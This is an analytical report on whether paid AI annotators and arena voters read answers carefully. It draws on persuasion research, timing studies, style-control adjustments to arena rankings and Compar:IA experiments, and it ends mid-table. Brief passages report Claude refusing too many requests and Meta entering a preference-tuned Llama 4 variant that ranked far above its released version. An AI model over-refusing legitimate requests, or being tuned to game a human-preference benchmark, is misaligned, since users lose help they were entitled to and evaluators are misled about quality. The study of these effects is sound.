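- Outcome-relevant involvement means that the issue affects something people want to gain or avoid, as in the exam and razor experiments. Involved people agreed more than others with strong arguments and, less consistently, agreed less with weak ones.
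- Value-relevant involvement means that the issue touches people's convictions. Involved people were harder to persuade than others.
- Impression-relevant involvement means that people care how their opinion will look to someone else. Involved people were slightly harder to persuade.

Petty and Cacioppo replied that this did not require separate theories. They argued that personal relevance of any kind makes people think more, and that strong convictions can then bias the thinking. Whichever side is right, only outcome-relevant involvement produced the pattern that the interaction test is meant to detect. An arena voter who asks about gun control may care a great deal, read both answers closely and still vote for the one that matches their own view.

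A later meta-analysis tested the interaction directly. According to Simply Psychology's online reference article *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Carpenter's 2015 analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. This is better evidence than any single experiment, because chance errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. But averaging cannot correct an error that the studies share. The average would be too high if psychologists published only the experiments in which the interaction appeared, or if most of them chose their arguments by a method that favored the prediction.

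### Need for cognition and the replication dispute

The replication attempt with the most thorough follow-up concerns need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris invited students who had scored in the top or bottom third on a questionnaire about this trait. The students read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their university, then rated the arguments' quality and persuasiveness. Both groups rated the strong arguments higher, but the gap was larger among the students who enjoyed thinking.

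Psychologists often measure such effects with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains once the other factors are set aside. In the 1983 study, it was 0.59 for argument strength and 0.17 for the interaction between argument strength and need for cognition. Both values are very large for social psychology, and the study had only about 115 students.

Many Labs 3, a project published in 2016, tested this finding and nine others to see whether results change over the course of a semester. The test using the exam arguments had 2,365 participants at 20 sites. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". Students again rated the strong arguments higher, but the size of the difference did not reliably depend on their need for cognition. The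 interaction explained about 0.005% of the variation in ratings, and the 95% confidence interval did not extend above 0.2%.

The effect of argument strength also fell sharply, from a partial eta squared of 0.59 to 0.033. The gap between ratings of strong and weak arguments was about 2.4 standard deviations in the original and 0.4 in the replication. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random student who read the strong version would have given a higher rating than a random student who read the weak version about 95% of the time in 1983 and about 60% of the time in Many Labs 3.

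Several technical explanations do not fully account for the missing interaction. Many Labs 3 measured need for cognition with only six questions, which were less reliable than the original questionnaire (0.67 against 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Lower reliability weakens an interaction, but by this arithmetic the interaction would only fall from 0.17 to roughly 0.13. The 1983 study left out people with middling scores, which exaggerates differences, but Many Labs 3 still found no interaction when it did the same. The interaction also did not tend to be stronger at sites where students distinguished more clearly between strong and weak arguments.

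Another possibility is that most participants skimmed. They worked through up to ten short tasks in about half an hour, and if nearly everyone read quickly, differences in how much people enjoy thinking would have had little effect. This is a conjecture, though, and participants rated their own attention at about 4 out of 5. If it is right, the session was more like an annotation shift than like the 1983 experiment, and people who skim can still tell good arguments from bad ones, but only slightly better than chance.

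Seven of the ten findings in Many Labs 3 failed to appear at all, so the trouble was not peculiar to research on persuasion.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that earlier work on their model gave reasons to expect problems with the Many Labs 3 procedure. In *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications* (2017), Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these suspected problems by running a revised procedure alongside the Many Labs 3 version. The interaction appeared only with the revised procedure.

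The original replicators, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*. The interaction appeared again with the revised procedure (p < .001), but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found. The advantage of the revised procedure over the Many Labs 3 procedure did not replicate (p = .135). Ebersole and colleagues nevertheless recommended the revised procedure for future work, provided that the samples are large.

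The exchange established that the interaction exists and is small. Ebersole and colleagues report its size as f² = 0.025, where f² is the variation the interaction explains divided by the variation left unexplained. The 1983 result is about 0.20, eight times as large. Researchers need about 315 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.025. With 150, a typical number for the older experiments, the chance is about 50%. Experiments that change what is at stake may produce larger interactions than studies that use a personality questionnaire, so this calculation is a reason for caution about the older results but does not correct them.

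It is less clear whether the procedure matters. The largest effect compatible with the Many Labs 3 data is smaller than the smallest one compatible with the 2017 data from the revised procedure, which suggests that something differed. But when the same sites ran both procedures, the comparison did not confirm that the procedure was responsible.

Results may also depend on who takes part. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024), in *Recruitment strategies bias sampling and shape replicability*, varied how they advertised studies to a total of 1,009 North American students. Some advertisements mentioned cash or quickly earned course credit, and others described the study as fun or its topic as interesting. The wording affected which students found a study appealing and which turned up, depending on whether they cared more about rewards or the experience. It sometimes also affected whether a known finding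 replicated. Annotation companies recruit with pay, while arenas attract people who want to try the models, so the two groups could respond differently to the same pair of answers even under identical conditions.

Because the interaction is small, a company that screened its annotators for need for cognition should expect them to be only modestly better at separating good AI answers from bad ones. Researchers who study arenas may have many thousands of votes, enough to detect interactions that a laboratory study of 150 students would miss half the time.

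### Is argument quality defined by its effects?

Even an interaction that always replicated would be weak support for the theory if the definitions guaranteed it. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objected in 1990 that choosing strong arguments by the favorable thoughts they prompt makes the prediction about attentive readers impossible to refute. He compared the finding that strong arguments persuade attentive readers more to the finding that bachelors are unmarried. If attentive readers were not more persuaded by the strong version, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments or had failed to make people attentive.

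The same difficulty can affect elaboration. Simply Psychology notes that researchers seldom measure directly how much participants think, and usually infer it from the effect of argument quality. If they also identify strong arguments by their effect on people who think carefully, no result can contradict the theory. To avoid this, researchers need a separate measure of thinking. Lindenberger (2025), in a master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, distinguishes measures of how much people actually thought, such as lists of their thoughts, from ratings of how much they believe they thought.

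In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, argumentation scholars tested whether Petty and Cacioppo's nine strong and nine weak arguments for the exam also differed by a standard that did not depend on persuasion. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, divided each argument into steps and asked a fixed set of critical questions about each step. One strong argument, for example, claims that the exam raised grades at Duke University by making students work harder. The judges asked whether the rise might have another explanation and decided that it might, since students could have stopped wasting time on irrelevant subjects.

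Overall, 90% of the judges' answers about the strong arguments were favorable and 3% were unfavorable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak arguments. The arguments that the pretest had selected as strong were therefore also better on independent grounds, which answers part of O'Keefe's objection. O'Keefe had written that the strong messages made better arguments.

The judges also found the weak arguments worse than the strong ones both in the desirability of the claimed benefits and in the evidence that the exam would produce them. When ordinary readers rated the same material for Areni and Lutz's *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, their ratings differed only in desirability.

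An experiment in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* tested whether readers would notice bad evidence when the promised benefits were equally desirable. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a proposal for an oral final exam, either at their own university the next year or at another university in about ten years. Every version promised higher grades, better teachers and higher starting salaries, but the weak versions gave worse evidence for each promise. For instance, they mentioned that the university where grades had improved had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, and they supported the salary claim with an example from a hotel and catering school.

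The weak versions persuaded students just as well as the strong ones, even among students the exam would affect. The comparison among those students had only 15 people per group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. The students' written thoughts are more informative. Only 2 of the 302 mentioned any of the planted weaknesses, although the researchers had pretested the material and thought the flaws were easy to see.

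Weak arguments in other persuasion studies have often been weak in ways that are easier to notice. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* analyzes weak arguments from published studies. Some claimed less favorable consequences than the strong arguments did, and others claimed consequences that were irrelevant to the participants. *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* makes the related complaint that researchers have generally treated argument quality as a convenient tool and not as a concept that needs a theory.

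Checkable AI answers partly avoid the circularity, because a researcher can establish which answer is faulty before any rater sees it. If attentive raters then prefer the faulty answer, the researcher cannot conclude that it was the strong one, because it still contains the error. The prediction that scrutiny leads people to the better answer could therefore turn out to be false, which makes it worth testing.

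The theory does not strictly predict that motivated raters will catch errors, because readers can think hard about a false claim and still find it convincing. Motivated raters who miss an error may have read too quickly, or they may have read carefully but lacked the knowledge to see it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary effort and knowledge separately.

The choice of errors can also reintroduce circularity. Suppose researchers collect 100 wrong answers, keep the 30 whose errors pilot raters noticed when reading carefully, and then report that careful raters detect errors better than hurried ones. This selects for the result, much as a pretest for favorable thoughts does. A random sample of the errors that models make would avoid this, although even careful raters would probably miss more of them.

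### One route instead of two

In 1999, Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson proposed the unimodel, in which all persuasion works the same way. People treat arguments and cues alike as evidence and reason from both with if-then rules. A reader may believe that if an expert recommends something, it is probably good, and that if an exam raises salaries, it is worth having. Pieces of evidence differ in how hard they are to process and how relevant the reader considers them. People with little motivation or capacity use the evidence that is easy to process.

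Simply Psychology summarizes two objections that Kruglanski and Thompson raised against the classic experiments. The arguments were usually long and complex while the cues were short and simple, so the interaction might reflect difficulty rather than the difference between arguments and cues. The cues also tended to be less relevant to the judgment than the arguments were. Kruglanski and Thompson argued that the pattern reverses when the source information is hard to process. For example, an expert's résumé several pages long influences only people who think about it carefully. When cues and arguments are equally demanding and relevant, the gap between the two routes tends to disappear.

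Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model reply that careful readers treat the long résumé as an argument, since the model already allows one feature to play several roles. Critics consider this too convenient because researchers can choose the role after seeing the results. The reply would be more persuasive if researchers specified the role beforehand.

Classic experiments are not the only place where difficulty and type coincide. A rater sees the length and headings of an AI answer at a glance but may need several minutes to find a mistake in its reasoning. Ordinary arena votes therefore cannot show whether hurried voters favor headings because headings are cues or because they are easy to see. The two accounts make different predictions only when researchers vary difficulty and type independently:

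| Difference between the two answers | Prediction if cues and content work by different routes | Prediction if only difficulty matters |
|---|---|---|
| One gives an obviously wrong total in its first line | Counts more with careful raters | Counts about equally with hurried and careful raters |
| One has an error deep in a long derivation | Counts more with careful raters | Counts more with careful raters |
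| One has neat headings | Counts more with hurried raters | Counts more with hurried raters, who take in little else |
| One cites fifteen sources whose standing takes effort to judge | Counts more with hurried raters | Counts more with careful raters |

The wrong total and the fifteen sources are the informative cases. If hurried raters reject the wrong total as reliably as careful raters do, they are using content when it is easy to use. If careful raters give more credit than hurried ones to an answer whose impressive sources do not support its claims, then extra effort has led them to give more weight to something other than correctness. A defender of the two-route theory could still say that hurried raters merely count the references while careful raters treat them as arguments. Researchers would therefore need to record both the number and the apparent standing of the sources, and state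 in advance which they expect to matter.

The accounts also differ on why a rater favors long answers. In the single-route account, "longer answers are more complete" is a premise like any other, and it may be sensible if the long answers the rater has checked usually were more complete. The rater errs by giving it too much weight for the pair at hand. Telling raters that the longer answers in this set are no more likely to be correct should then reduce their preference for length, even if they read no more closely. The heuristic-systematic model predicts the same, because people apply a heuristic only when they consider it reliable. The elaboration likelihood model gives less reason to expect a change when length works by creating a favorable feeling rather than through an inference.

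Companies could also make the content easier to judge, for example by showing whether each program passed a set of tests. On the single-route view, this should help even raters who remain rushed and indifferent, because a test result takes no more effort to read than a heading. The two-route theories also predict some benefit, because test results make raters better able to judge, but they predict that indifferent raters will use the results less.

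## Working conditions of paid annotators and arena voters

The laboratory experiments raised or lowered scrutiny by changing one condition at a time, such as whether a proposal would affect the participants. Annotators and arena voters face several conditions at once, and some can raise scrutiny while others lower it. For example, an arena voter may care about the question but know that nobody will check the vote, and an annotator may expect a check but have no interest in the question.

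Personal relevance, accountability and pay can affect raters' motivation, while time and knowledge can affect their ability. Documents and time logs show whether raters had reason and opportunity to read carefully, but not whether they did.

### How long it takes to read two answers

The French Ministry of Culture runs Compar:IA, a public arena, to collect votes on AI answers in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of these votes, reports that the median answer has 691 tokens, the word pieces that language models produce. The middle half of the answers have between 380 and 1,138 tokens.

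For English, a common rule of thumb is 0.75 words per token, which makes the median answer about 520 words long. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. Reading two median answers once would therefore take

2 × 691 × 0.75 / 238 ≈ 4.4 minutes

Language models usually split French into more tokens per word than English. At 0.6 words per token, the estimated reading time falls to about 3.5 minutes. With the English conversion, two answers at the 25th percentile of length take 2.4 minutes to read, and two at the 75th percentile take 7.2 minutes.

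These figures cover a single reading without any checking, such as running a program or looking up a court ruling, which would take longer. Careful raters will sometimes need less time, for example when the first sentence of one answer contains an obvious mistake. Voters can also start reading while the answers are still appearing, so the time between the end of an answer and the vote can understate how long they read.

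### How long annotators take

The most useful measurement of annotators' time comes from a small study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Four annotators compared pairs of long answers that a language model had written to difficult questions about news reports, Wikipedia pages, restaurant and business reviews, and AI papers. Software logged the time they spent on each item. Choosing between two answers took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose to 455 seconds.

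An average reader can read about 1,660 words in 419 seconds, enough to finish two median-length Compar:IA answers with more than two and a half minutes left. These annotators therefore had time to scrutinize the answers, if they spent it reading. The researchers excluded times far from the median to reduce the influence of breaks.

Seven minutes may also be unusually long, because the researchers chose questions that required reasoning or judgment and wanted detailed comments on every answer. Even so, the annotators agreed only moderately about which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

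At the other extreme, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that five professional annotators who made plain choices averaged 45.2 seconds per comparison. Du's preprint promotes a different method, in which annotators use sliders to show how much they support and oppose each answer. A second group of five used the sliders and averaged 38.1 seconds. It is surprising that setting several sliders took less time than making one choice, and Du does not explain how the times were recorded.

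The 45-second figure also leaves an average reader time for only about 180 words, including the question and both answers. Some of the comparisons were between summaries of documents, and a careful judge would have to read the document too. Either the texts were very short, the annotators skimmed, or the figure is wrong. The figure is too weak to use as an estimate for the industry.

In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers briefed by the researchers spent an average of 148.1 seconds on each pair of charts, which falls between these two figures. They rated each chart before choosing between them, which adds to the time, but a chart takes less reading than a long answer. The times in these studies differ by a factor of nine, and much of the difference may come from the material and the instructions.

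Press reports suggest that large contracting firms can set tight time limits. Davey Alba reported for Bloomberg in 2023 that contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot had as little as three minutes for some tasks. An average person reads about 710 words in three minutes, which is less than two median Compar:IA answers in English. At that speed, even a conscientious contractor would have to skip part of a pair that long to meet the deadline.

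### Pay and checks on annotators

The way a company calculates pay can encourage or discourage careful work. An annotator who takes 419 seconds per comparison completes about 8.6 an hour, while one who takes 45 seconds completes 80. If the company pays $20 an hour (an invented figure), a comparison costs $2.33 at the slower pace and $0.25 at the faster one. The company therefore saves money by shortening the time per comparison, and the loss in quality is harder to see than the saving.

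An annotator paid per comparison who spends twice as long on a difficult pair earns half as much per hour for that pair. Hourly pay removes this penalty, but a quota can bring it back. Alba also reported that some of the Google contractors earned as little as $14 an hour. None of the timing studies varied pay, so they cannot show how much more carefully people read when they earn more.

Companies know which annotator made each judgment, which gives them a means of control that arenas usually lack. In Du's study, annotators had two hours of training, practiced on 100 examples with feedback and attended regular calibration sessions. CH-Wang and colleagues had their annotators briefly explain each choice. Tetlock's experiments suggest that this should encourage scrutiny if annotators know before they read that they will have to explain their choices.

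Calibration can also pass a supervisor's taste for thorough-looking answers on to annotators. Companies often use agreement among annotators as a sign of quality, but it does not reveal this problem, because two annotators who always choose the longer answer will always agree.

Annotators can disagree even when they are careful. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science undergraduates who were enthusiastic about language technology. The students rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on features including reasoning, organization and writing style. They had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and could ask the researchers for clarification, but their agreement was often close to chance level. Careful readers apply different criteria to such questions, so a company that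 dismissed annotators for disagreeing could lose some of its most careful ones.

### What annotators care about and know

Annotators seldom have a personal stake in the answers, because someone else wrote the question and they will not follow the advice, submit the essay or run the program. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, another language model wrote the question. Annotators are like the students who read about an exam ten years away, except that they have a job to keep. Any motivation has to come mainly from their employer or their own professional standards.

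Paid annotators also have little control over whether the questions suit their knowledge. Charles Rollet reported for TechCrunch in December 2024 that contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models could no longer skip prompts that required specialized knowledge. New guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the expertise. Any rater can judge whether an answer is polite, tidy and complete-looking, so a rating based only on the parts of a medical answer that the rater understands may rest largely on such cues. Google could give these ratings less weight if the notes stay attached to the data.

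Companies can also give annotators material that partly replaces prior knowledge. In the pilot for the 419-second study, annotators saw the document the answers were based on, so they could check claims against it. Someone who knows little about astronomy can still check whether an article gives the distance that an answer says it does. This works for summaries and for questions about a document, but not for a legal question with no document attached.

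Recruiting specialists is the more direct solution, and Du's annotators reportedly had relevant backgrounds. Specialists rating answers in their own field have the ability that the theories require, but they may lack the motivation, and they still face the same deadline.

### What arena voters have at stake

Arena voters usually choose their own questions. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, anyone may enter as many prompts and cast as many votes as they like on the site, formerly called Chatbot Arena and now Arena. Participants include AI enthusiasts, students, researchers and developers. A programmer who asks how to fix a bug in her own code wants a correct answer and can test it immediately. The answer is more relevant to her than to a paid annotator, and she may also know more about the subject.

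Many arena questions are demanding enough for this to be plausible. In 2025, LMArena analyzed 140,000 text conversations from its site and released them to researchers (LMArena, 2025). According to its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 37% of new prompts on the redesigned site counted as hard, 26% involved coding and 7% involved mathematics, with some overlap between categories. *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025), a company profile written for investors, reported that about 75% of each day's prompts were new in December 2024. This suggests that most visitors do not simply copy a popular test question, though they may still ask new questions idly.

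Visitors who ask a question may still lack the motive or the knowledge to judge the answers. A visitor who asks what a blood test result means cares about the answer but may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. A visitor who asks for the capital of a country they know well can spot an error immediately but has little reason to care about the result. Conditions are better for coding questions, because visitors with a real problem can often test the answer.

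Visitors to Compar:IA may not always choose their own questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied the platform's conversations and found that schools and universities use it widely. Visitors can type a question or choose one that the site suggests. The study examined identical prompts from several visitors, which included short factual questions, such as the capital of France, and longer exercises entered word for word. A student who enters an exercise because a teacher asked for it did not really choose the question.

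Arenas also differ in whether a vote affects the voter's own conversation. LMArena draws two new anonymous models after each vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, so voting for the better model does not let the visitor use it for the next question. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena in which comparisons appear occasionally during a user's ordinary conversation with a model. The conversation continues with the answer the user chose, so a user who picks a bad answer has to work with it, at least for the next turn. This should encourage more scrutiny than a vote that only affects a public ranking.

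### Incentives and checks in arenas

Arenas do not pay voters, so voters have no financial reason to hurry. They can take as long as they like and can leave without voting. On Compar:IA, only 36% of the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied ended in a final vote. An indifferent visitor may therefore be less likely to vote at all, whereas an indifferent annotator normally has to choose in order to get paid. Scale AI lets users skip a comparison before they see the answers. This should remove some unwilling raters without letting people avoid hard choices after reading the answers.

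Arenas do little to reward careful votes. Zhao and colleagues argue that people visit mainly for free access to language models. A visitor who votes to learn the models' names has no incentive to read the answers first, since a random vote also reveals them. It is unknown whether many people vote for this reason. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no study had examined the incentives or behavior of average arena voters.

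Zhao and colleagues also reviewed Chatbot Arena's quality checks, which included bot detection, limits on daily votes from one internet address, and comparisons of a user's votes with earlier voting patterns. They concluded that these checks mostly filter out bots and do little to separate careful voters from careless ones. The bot checks could also fail, as the researchers showed in October 2024 by using a program to enter 100 questions and vote. They had it vote only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking. The researchers also simulated the effect of random votes on the ranking.

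Comparing a user's votes with historical patterns is a poor way to find people who rely on surface cues. It can identify someone who always votes for one company's models. But if many voters prefer answers with headings, someone who chooses by headings alone will look normal. The check is more likely to flag a specialist who consistently prefers short, correct answers that other voters dislike.

Anonymity also reduces accountability. Compar:IA requires no account, and nobody asks LMArena's voters to defend a choice. Scale AI admits only verified users and limits each person to one account, which makes manipulation harder but does not test whether they vote thoughtfully. About 60% of Scale AI's participants had made three or fewer comparisons. That leaves little time to get tired or bored, but also little chance to learn from mistakes, and the site does not tell participants when they have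 chosen a wrong answer.

In Scale AI's arena, 88.6% of participants have at least a college degree, and the company estimates that most of their questions require no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. Most participants may therefore know enough to judge ordinary answers, although a degree in history does not help much with a question about tax. These figures come from one arena with verified users and may not apply to sites that anyone can enter anonymously.

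### Do arena voters decide in two seconds?

The strongest claim about careless voting comes from Surge AI, which sells annotation to AI developers and so benefits if they distrust free arena votes. In a post criticizing LMArena, the company wrote that "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite." It repeats the two-second figure to explain why voters do not check facts, but gives no data on how long voters spend.

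An average reader covers about eight words in two seconds, less than 1% of two median Compar:IA answers. Voters who decided that quickly could hardly use anything except the layout, the length and perhaps a few opening words. The claim that most voters decide in two seconds is therefore much stronger than the claim that voters often skim, and it needs direct evidence.

Surge AI's staff reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure depends on which votes the company selected and how many questions had a correct answer. If the sample was random and every vote named a winner, the result looks alarming, because choosing at random would have produced about the same rate of disagreement. Zhao and colleagues' students also often disagreed, even with no time limit.

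Surge AI describes two of the votes. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117, so a voter could have found the error by calculating the areas. In the other, the winning answer misstated when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. A voter who did not remember the film could have read both answers slowly and still chosen the wrong one. Neither example shows how quickly the person voted.

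One study has measured how long arena visitors take to vote, though on websites rather than text. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), Chi, Hsu and colleagues, some of whom work for Arena, analyzed 6,858 votes from its Code Arena in July 2026. Visitors there ask two anonymous models to build a website and then try both versions. The median time from the models' last message to the vote was 188 seconds, and the mean was 230.

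These numbers do not refute Surge AI, because Chi and colleagues kept only votes from visitors who had spent between 60 seconds and ten minutes on the websites. They do not report how many votes this time limit removed. Trying out a game or an online store also takes longer than reading two explanations of inflation, and may be more fun. Still, thousands of people spent at least a minute before voting, so not everyone who votes in arenas does so in two seconds.

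Arena records the times needed to settle the question, at least for websites. To test the claim for text, it could publish the full distribution of the time between the answers and the vote, along with the length of the answers. Zilinskas and colleagues propose measuring, with visitors' consent, how long they spend on a page and how they scroll. They warn against using the number of questions in a conversation instead, because a person may ask only one question and still read carefully.

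*compar:IA* (2026), the paper that describes the Compar:IA platform, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully or may rely on length, tone or formatting. It presents this as a possible limitation, without timing data or a measured share of such voters.

### What a change in delivery reveals

An experiment on Compar:IA provides more direct evidence that votes depend on something other than the text of the answers. From March 2026, the platform stored the models' first answers to save money. When a visitor entered a question that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer or reused an old one. New answers appeared gradually, over a median of 4.3 seconds, while reused answers usually appeared almost at once, in a median of 0.3 seconds.

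Chen and colleagues found that reusing an answer, which made it appear at once instead of gradually, lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points among votes that named a winner. The 265 texts that appeared both ways won 57% of these votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. When voters chose descriptions to go with their votes, they called the reused answers superficial and incorrect more often, and complete less often.

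The voters gave reasons about the content even though the content was the same, so their stated reasons are a poor guide to how closely they read. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot separate. Voters may give credit for work they can see, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually and skim a block that appears at once. Only the second explanation involves less careful reading.

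The visitors often asked simple questions to which both answers may have been correct, and in such cases a weak cue can decide the vote without anyone missing an error. Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for the random draw. The study shows that delivery can sway arena voters by a wide margin, but it did not vary how much they cared or knew, so it does not show that more motivated or knowledgeable voters would have resisted.

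When a provider is overloaded, its answers arrive more slowly for reasons unrelated to their content. In 324,029 conversations, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance that a visitor would ask another question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 22%. Slow answers were no more or less likely to win. Arena visitors have no deadline, but some give up when answers are slow, so they may also be unwilling to spend four minutes reading.

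### The conditions compared

The table shows whether each condition should raise or lower scrutiny according to the two theories. It does not rank the settings, because the evidence covers different tasks and the conditions have no common scale.

| Setting | Condition | Evidence | Direction for scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotation | Relevance | Others write the questions, and annotators do not use the answers | Lower |
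| Paid annotation | Accountability | Training and calibration in Du's study; written explanations in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues | Higher, unless annotators copy a reviewer's taste for cues |
| Paid annotation | Pay | Pay per comparison makes reading costly, while hourly pay does not; the timing studies did not vary pay | Depends on the contract |
| Paid annotation | Time | 419 seconds in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues; about 45 in Du's weaker one; press report of deadlines as short as three minutes | Mixed |
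| Paid annotation | Knowledge | Some projects recruit specialists or supply documents; press report of contractors who had to rate outside their expertise | Mixed |
| Arena | Relevance | Voters usually choose the question, but some use suggested prompts or school exercises | Often higher |
| Arena | Accountability | Votes are anonymous, and according to Zhao and colleagues the checks mostly target bots; Scale AI verifies users | Lower |
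| Arena | Pay | Voters gain no money by hurrying, but nothing by being careful either, and voting reveals the models' names | Mixed |
| Arena | Time | No deadline; a median of 188 seconds for websites in the study by Chi and colleagues, which excluded votes under a minute; no timing data behind Surge AI's two seconds | Unknown for text |
| Arena | Knowledge | Voters may know their own subject or may be asking because they do not; most questions in Scale AI's arena are easy | Depends on the question |

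## What arena votes show about presentation and quality

Arena votes are more direct evidence of how closely voters read than the voters' stakes, deadlines or knowledge. Arenas store the votes with the answers, so researchers can calculate how much more often the longer or more heavily formatted answer won.

Arena researchers began to do this after GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena in mid-2024. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, people would have expected it to rank far lower on a test of peak ability. The article reviews GPT-4o-mini's contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and notes that GPT-4o-mini wrote in lists with many line breaks and that Claude refused too many requests.

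### How style control works

Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang proposed a way to adjust the ranking for presentation in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the organization that then ran the arena. Their method, style control, has four steps:

1. Count the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in both answers.
2. Turn each count into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B), and rescale it so that one unit is one standard deviation. Before rescaling, 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, and 520 against 500 gives only 0.02.
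3. Add the four differences to the Bradley–Terry formula, each with its own weight g: P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + g₃Δ₃ + g₄Δ₄).
4. Find the model scores and weights that together make the recorded votes most probable, then rank the models by their scores alone.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models have equal scores, an answer that is one unit longer should win about 56% of the time. When the researchers left length out, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, because lists and length tend to occur together and part of the effect of length was attributed to lists.

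Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 points, and A's answers are on average 0.8 units longer. Length then accounts for 0.8 × 0.249, or about 0.20 points, of that lead. Adjusting for length leaves a lead of 0.21 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

In the real ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first.

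### What the adjustment cannot separate

Every model has its own score in the formula, so the length weight rises if models win more often when their answers are longer than usual for them. This need not be a bias. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

Refusals create the same problem in reverse. A model that declines a request usually writes a few plain sentences and often loses because it didn't help the voter. Style control would attribute part of that loss to the answer's short length and raise the model's adjusted score, even though the voter had a good reason to prefer the other answer. This could explain part of Claude's rise in 2024, but the published weights do not show how much.

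LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting.

Features that look stylistic can also be part of what the user asked for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji counts to the adjustment and used a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. An insulting answer to such a request follows the instructions, and a voter who prefers it may have read both answers carefully.

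### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the arena in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had released a different version to the public, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the arena.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers in them as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says that the arena did not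 specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental, but had not explained that the results did not apply to the free version.

LMArena ranked the released version of Meta's Maverick well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the news report *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

Two versions of one model ranked very differently, but presentation may not explain the whole gap, because tuning a model for conversation can also change its content. The custom version may have understood casual requests better or refused fewer of them. However, it dropped in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting, so presentation probably accounted for some of its success.

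The 2024 weights help explain why a developer might make a model's answers longer. If the length weight held for large differences, a model whose answers were two units longer than an equally good rival's would win about 62% of the votes. Even a slight preference for long answers, which a voter may hardly notice, benefits a model over many votes if its answers are always longer.

### Bold text and vocabulary on Compar:IA

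Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works for Compar:IA, applied style control to a wider set of features in September 2026. They kept 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner and reconstructed the text each visitor could see when voting. In 11% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so including the later answers would have counted text the voter had not yet read.

The researchers measured length, readability, sentence structure, vocabulary variety and five kinds of formatting. Their main measure of variety is the share of distinct words in a sliding 50-word window, which depends little on answer length. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changes the odds of winning, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

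| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
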